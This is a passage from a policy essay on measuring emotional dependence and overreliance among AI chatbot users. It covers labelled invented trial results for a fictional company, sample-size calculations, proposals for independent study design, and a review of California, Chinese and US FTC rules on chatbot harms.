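| Larkspur 4 (new) | 3.1% | 43% |
| Difference | −1.1 (−2.3 to 0.1) | 5 (−2 to 12) |
| Known errors | For Larkspur 4, clinicians confirmed 56 of the grader's 62 failures and found 6 more in 300 conversations that passed | People also rejected 7% of Larkspur 4's right answers, compared with 6% of Larkspur 3's |
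| Changes since last report | New grader; the old one gives 3.6% for Larkspur 3 and 2.8% for Larkspur 4 | None |
| Action limit | Interval includes a rise of 1 point | Interval includes a rise of 10 points |
| Outcome | Limit not reached | Limit reached; Northmere repeats the test before release |

With these details, an outsider can see that the 3.1% is probably too low. The clinicians found violations in 2% of the passing conversations they read. If that rate holds for all 1,938 that passed, the grader missed about 39. Adding the 56 confirmed failures gives 95 out of 2,000, or 4.7%. Because the clinicians read only 300 of the passing conversations, the true figure could be between about 3.5% and 7%. The clinicians should also check Larkspur 3's conversations, in case the grader misses more violations by one model than by the other.

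The overreliance test reached its limit because 400 people per model were too few to rule out a 10-point rise. If Northmere found the same 5-point rise with 1,600 people per model, the interval would be 1.6 to 8.4 points and the release could go ahead. Northmere should also report how often each model is wrong, since people may accept fewer errors in total from a more accurate model.

**Invented example: after eight weeks**

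| | Comparison with the old model | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Share of users whom the classifier flags for harmful attachment within four weeks | Share of users in whom clinicians find harmful attachment |
| Sample | 650,000 randomly assigned users per model | Interviews with 400 flagged and 2,000 unflagged users of Larkspur 4 |
| Result | 0.220% with Larkspur 3, 0.222% with Larkspur 4 | Between 0.12% and 0.27% |
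| Difference | 0.002 (−0.014 to 0.018) | No earlier estimate |
| Known errors | False-positive rate of about 0.1%; sensitivity between 45% and 100% | 180 of the flagged users were unaffected; the clinicians found no affected users among the unflagged |
| Changes since last report | None | First use of interviews |
| Action limit | Interval for the true change includes a rise of 0.03 points | Upper end reaches 0.3% |
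| Outcome | Limit reached; Northmere interviews more unflagged users | Limit not reached |

The flagged share rose by only 0.018 percentage points, but the true rise depends on the classifier's sensitivity, the share of affected users it catches. If sensitivity is 80%, the true rise is about 0.023 points, which is below the limit. But the interviews can't rule out a sensitivity of 45%, in which case the true rise could be 0.04 points. Northmere therefore has to find out how many affected users its classifier misses. If it had published only the two flagged shares, nobody outside the company could have spotted this uncertainty.

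**Invented example: after seven months**

| | Compulsive use | Unaided skill |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Share who tried to cut down, failed, and lost sleep, work or study time through their use | Change in score on work tasks done without AI |
| Sample | 8,000 volunteers per model who completed a six-month trial, with surveys linked to usage logs | 1,600 volunteers per model, tested before and after six months |
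| Result | 1.9% with Larkspur 3, 2.1% with Larkspur 4 | Slightly worse with Larkspur 4 |
| Difference | 0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) | −0.02 standard deviations (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| Known errors | 12% of each group dropped out; clinicians confirmed 41 of 50 reported cases | 9% of each group missed the final test |
| Changes since last report | None | New tasks, which Northmere tried out on both groups beforehand |
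| Action limit | Interval includes a rise of 1 point | Interval includes a fall of 0.1 standard deviations |
| Outcome | Limit not reached | Limit not reached |

The skill result shows only that the two models have similar effects. Both could be eroding people's skills at the same rate. To test that, Northmere would need another group that used less AI.

Comparing each model only with the one before also allows harm to build up slowly. If each of ten releases raised the share of affected users by 0.005 percentage points, many would pass the comparison, but all ten together would raise the share from 0.15% to 0.20%, an increase of a third. The company should set a limit on the level of harm as well as on the change between models, as Northmere does for prevalence.

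The company should say beforehand what it will do if a limit is reached. It might run a larger study, change how the model responds to attached users, or, if the harm is serious, go back to the old model.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose 0.15% of an old model's users are dependent and a company wants to know whether a new model raises this to 0.18%. In a service with a billion weekly users, that increase would mean 300,000 more dependent people.

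The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With these rates, the formula gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.001498 + 0.001797) / 0.0003² ≈ 287,000

The two groups would total 574,000 people, or about 0.06% of a billion users. A large lab can easily find that many, but academics can't, and even their biggest trials would include few affected people. At a rate of 0.15%, the MIT and OpenAI trial of 981 people would have had one or two, and the French trial of 12,365 would have had about 19.

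The figure of 287,000 also holds only if the company classifies everyone correctly. If it detected 80% of true cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would need about 630,000 people per group, because false positives add noise and missed cases shrink the difference between groups.

The strict action limit also causes some false alarms. With 287,000 people per group, perfect classification and a limit of 0.03 points, a new model that changed nothing would still reach the limit about one time in six. Larger groups would make false alarms less frequent.

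Smaller companies may not need such huge trials. If 2% of a companion app's users were dependent, the company could detect the same proportional rise, to 2.4%, with about 21,000 people per group. Academics could detect a doubling from 0.15% to 0.30% with nearly 16,000 per group. They can also compare average dependence scores or unaided skills with far fewer people, although an average can hide serious harm to a few.

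### Who should run the studies

Only the companies can randomly assign hundreds of thousands of their users to different models, but a company that runs a study alone can decide not to publish it.

Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes court filings about Project Mercury, a 2020 study Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings accuse Meta of then ending the project without publishing the results.

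The filings come from a law firm suing Meta on behalf of school districts, and the underlying documents were not public when Insurance Journal reported on them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. Fast Company reported that he pointed to "expectation effects", meaning that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it.

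That objection is reasonable, but it is a reason to publish the study with a warning or to run a better one. According to the filings, one of Meta's researchers thought the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Outsiders can't judge who was right without the data.

In August 2026 a senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't release its user research because people would misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. In July a former Facebook safety executive had testified that Meta's definition of "problematic use" was deficient and lacked data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*. Outsiders can't correct a bad definition if the company keeps its research private.

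Working with academics helps, but it doesn't make a study independent. The company may still control the data, the choice of questions and whether the research continues. Outside researchers may avoid a question for fear of losing access, even if nobody tells them to. Three Facebook employees wrote the company's 2019 study of problematic use. OpenAI improved on this by bringing in the MIT Media Lab for its 2025 study, but nobody outside the company could rerun its analysis of millions of private conversations.

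The company's commercial interests can also affect what it does with a result. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a former Meta data scientist told an Oakland jury that Meta had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of concerns about core metrics. A team that has to keep usage high shouldn't also decide how much dependence is acceptable.

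A better arrangement would divide the work:

- The company assigns users to models, runs the classifier and keeps the conversations on its own servers.
- Outside researchers choose the main outcomes and action limits before the trial, and can publish whatever they find. The company can check drafts for private information but can't block them.
- Clinicians whom the company doesn't employ interview users without knowing whom the classifier flagged.
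- An auditor reruns the analysis on the original data and checks that the company hasn't left out any trials.

If each company chooses and pays its own outside researchers, those who want more work have a reason to judge it gently. Companies could instead pay into a common fund that a regulator or research council distributes.

### What the law requires companies to measure

Several governments now require chatbot companies to collect or report information about their users, but none of the four sets of requirements below includes a rate of dependence.

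| Rule | What companies must count or assess | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Crisis referrals each year | A state office, which publishes the data |
| California's Adam's Law | Harms to children, using methods the company chooses | An auditor; the Attorney General and the public get summaries |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | User numbers, time spent and ages, among other things | Provincial internet regulators |
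| US Federal Trade Commission's companion inquiry | Time spent by age group, plus the company's own metrics, thresholds and research | The Commission |

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), is the state's first law on companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough to include some general-purpose chatbots. As enacted, it requires companies to report each year, starting July 1, 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't mention dependence.

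The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users are in distress, if the company has more users, or if its classifier gets better at detecting distress or raises more false alarms. The company can't explain this in its report to the state, because the law limits the report to the listed information. An early draft of the law, available from LegiPlex, would have required a count of how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, which would have revealed more about the chatbot's behaviour.

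SB 243 also requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but according to Daily Journal, it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Two companies could follow the law with very different classifiers, and their numbers wouldn't be comparable.

In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law (SB 1119), which protects children who use companion chatbots. It replaces SB 243's special rules for minors, and most of its requirements start on July 1, 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). From then on, companies that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot.

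The statute, in the text published by CalMatters (2026), covers "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm", which could include some cases of dependence. Companies must summarise their results, describe their methods and, if they used only public benchmarks, explain why. They must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support or suggesting that they need to return often. A company could check this with simulated conversations, but the law doesn't require companies to find out how many children are dependent. The law also doesn't specify sample sizes, error rates or action limits.

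Large companies must get an independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before they first release a companion chatbot, whichever is later, and usually every two years after that. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other US law requires such child risk assessments and audits of companion chatbot companies.

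The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The Attorney General can request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would have required the Attorney General to set up a process for qualified researchers. The final law has none, so academics may be unable to check the companies' figures.

China's rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026), address dependence more directly. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies must not induce emotional dependence, and must remind users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are talking to an AI. After every two hours of continuous use,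 companies must also remind these users how long they have been talking.

To follow these rules, a company must decide which users show signs of dependence. But the summary doesn't define those signs or set a standard for accuracy, so one company could flag 0.1% of its users and another 10%. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launching a service and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers user numbers, ages and time spent, which a regulator could easily mistake for evidence of dependence. The rules also exclude work assistants and educational services, where overreliance may be most common.

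The most detailed request for information came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in September 2025 ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers. Its *Order to File a Special Report* asks for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of the minutes people spend with a companion product, by month and age group. The 95th percentile is useful because the average could stay the same while the heaviest users spent much more time with the product.

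The order also requires companies to report what metrics and thresholds they used before release, how they monitored harm afterwards, and which safeguards they rejected and why. It covers all research on harm, including A/B tests, and counts excessive use as a possible harm, so a company would have to hand over a study like Project Mercury.

But the FTC's inquiry is a single one and doesn't create a regular duty to report. The FTC lets companies use their own definitions and will report confidential business information only in aggregated or anonymous form. It has apparently not published any findings from the inquiry.

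The FTC has also been investigating AI companies more broadly, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October, Washenko (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the agency was looking into possible consumer harms at the two companies. Subpoenas may uncover useful documents, but they can't produce studies a company never ran.

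### Objections

Some users will worry about their privacy, but for the large comparison between models, the company needs to publish only the number of users in each group and the number flagged. It should link surveys, logs and conversations only for users who agree to it.

If a company invited only flagged users to interviews, each of them would learn from the invitation that a classifier had labeled them dependent. Northmere also invites unflagged users, so only one in six interviewees has been flagged. The invitation should explain this, and nobody should lose access to the chatbot for declining.

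Companies could game the measures. The easiest way to reduce signs of attachment might be to make a chatbot refuse to discuss loneliness, which would leave lonely users with less help. A company could also make its classifier less sensitive. Outside researchers can make gaming harder by keeping some test conversations secret and checking the classifier's errors after every change. The company should also report whether lonely users get the help they ask for.

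Whether a product has a safeguard is an especially poor measure of its safety. According to the headline of Stanciuc's article, two in a thousand teenagers used Instagram's optional break reminder. A company could truthfully report that it offered the reminder to every teenager, even though almost none of them used it. Companies should report how many people use a safeguard and how it affects them in a randomised trial.

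A good measure wouldn't count Deniz, the invented user who is happy with his AI companion, as dependent, and publishing a prevalence figure doesn't restrict him. These points address the objection some users will raise that their relationship with a chatbot is nobody else's business.

If the company makes the chatbot colder to protect a few users, a contented user like Deniz could lose something he values. The company should therefore measure what contented users lose from a change, and first try protections that people can choose for themselves, such as limits they can't immediately override. Adults should be free to refuse these.

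The case for restrictions is stronger for children, but it still requires evidence. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns against moral panic and blanket bans, and favours transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Policymakers who take that advice need better measurements to tell which harms are real.

The hardest objection to answer is that honest companies will suffer for publishing first. A lab that reports that 0.15% of its users are dependent will get bad headlines, while a competitor that has never looked can say it has no evidence of a problem. Lawyers may then use the honest lab's research against it, as the school districts' lawyers are doing with Project Mercury, so the safest legal strategy could be not to do the research.

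Regulators should require every company above a certain size to make the same measurements and publish them on the same date. Journalists and users could then compare the companies, and a lab that measured carefully wouldn't stand out merely because it had results to report. Requiring companies only to publish the studies they already have would draw even more attention to the labs that had done them.

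Regulators could also promise not to fine a company just for finding a high rate, if it used the agreed method and acted when the rate reached a limit. This protection shouldn't cover companies that hide or ignore results, and it shouldn't stop injured users from suing. Some companies would still worry about lawsuits, but they could no longer avoid the evidence by refusing to collect it.
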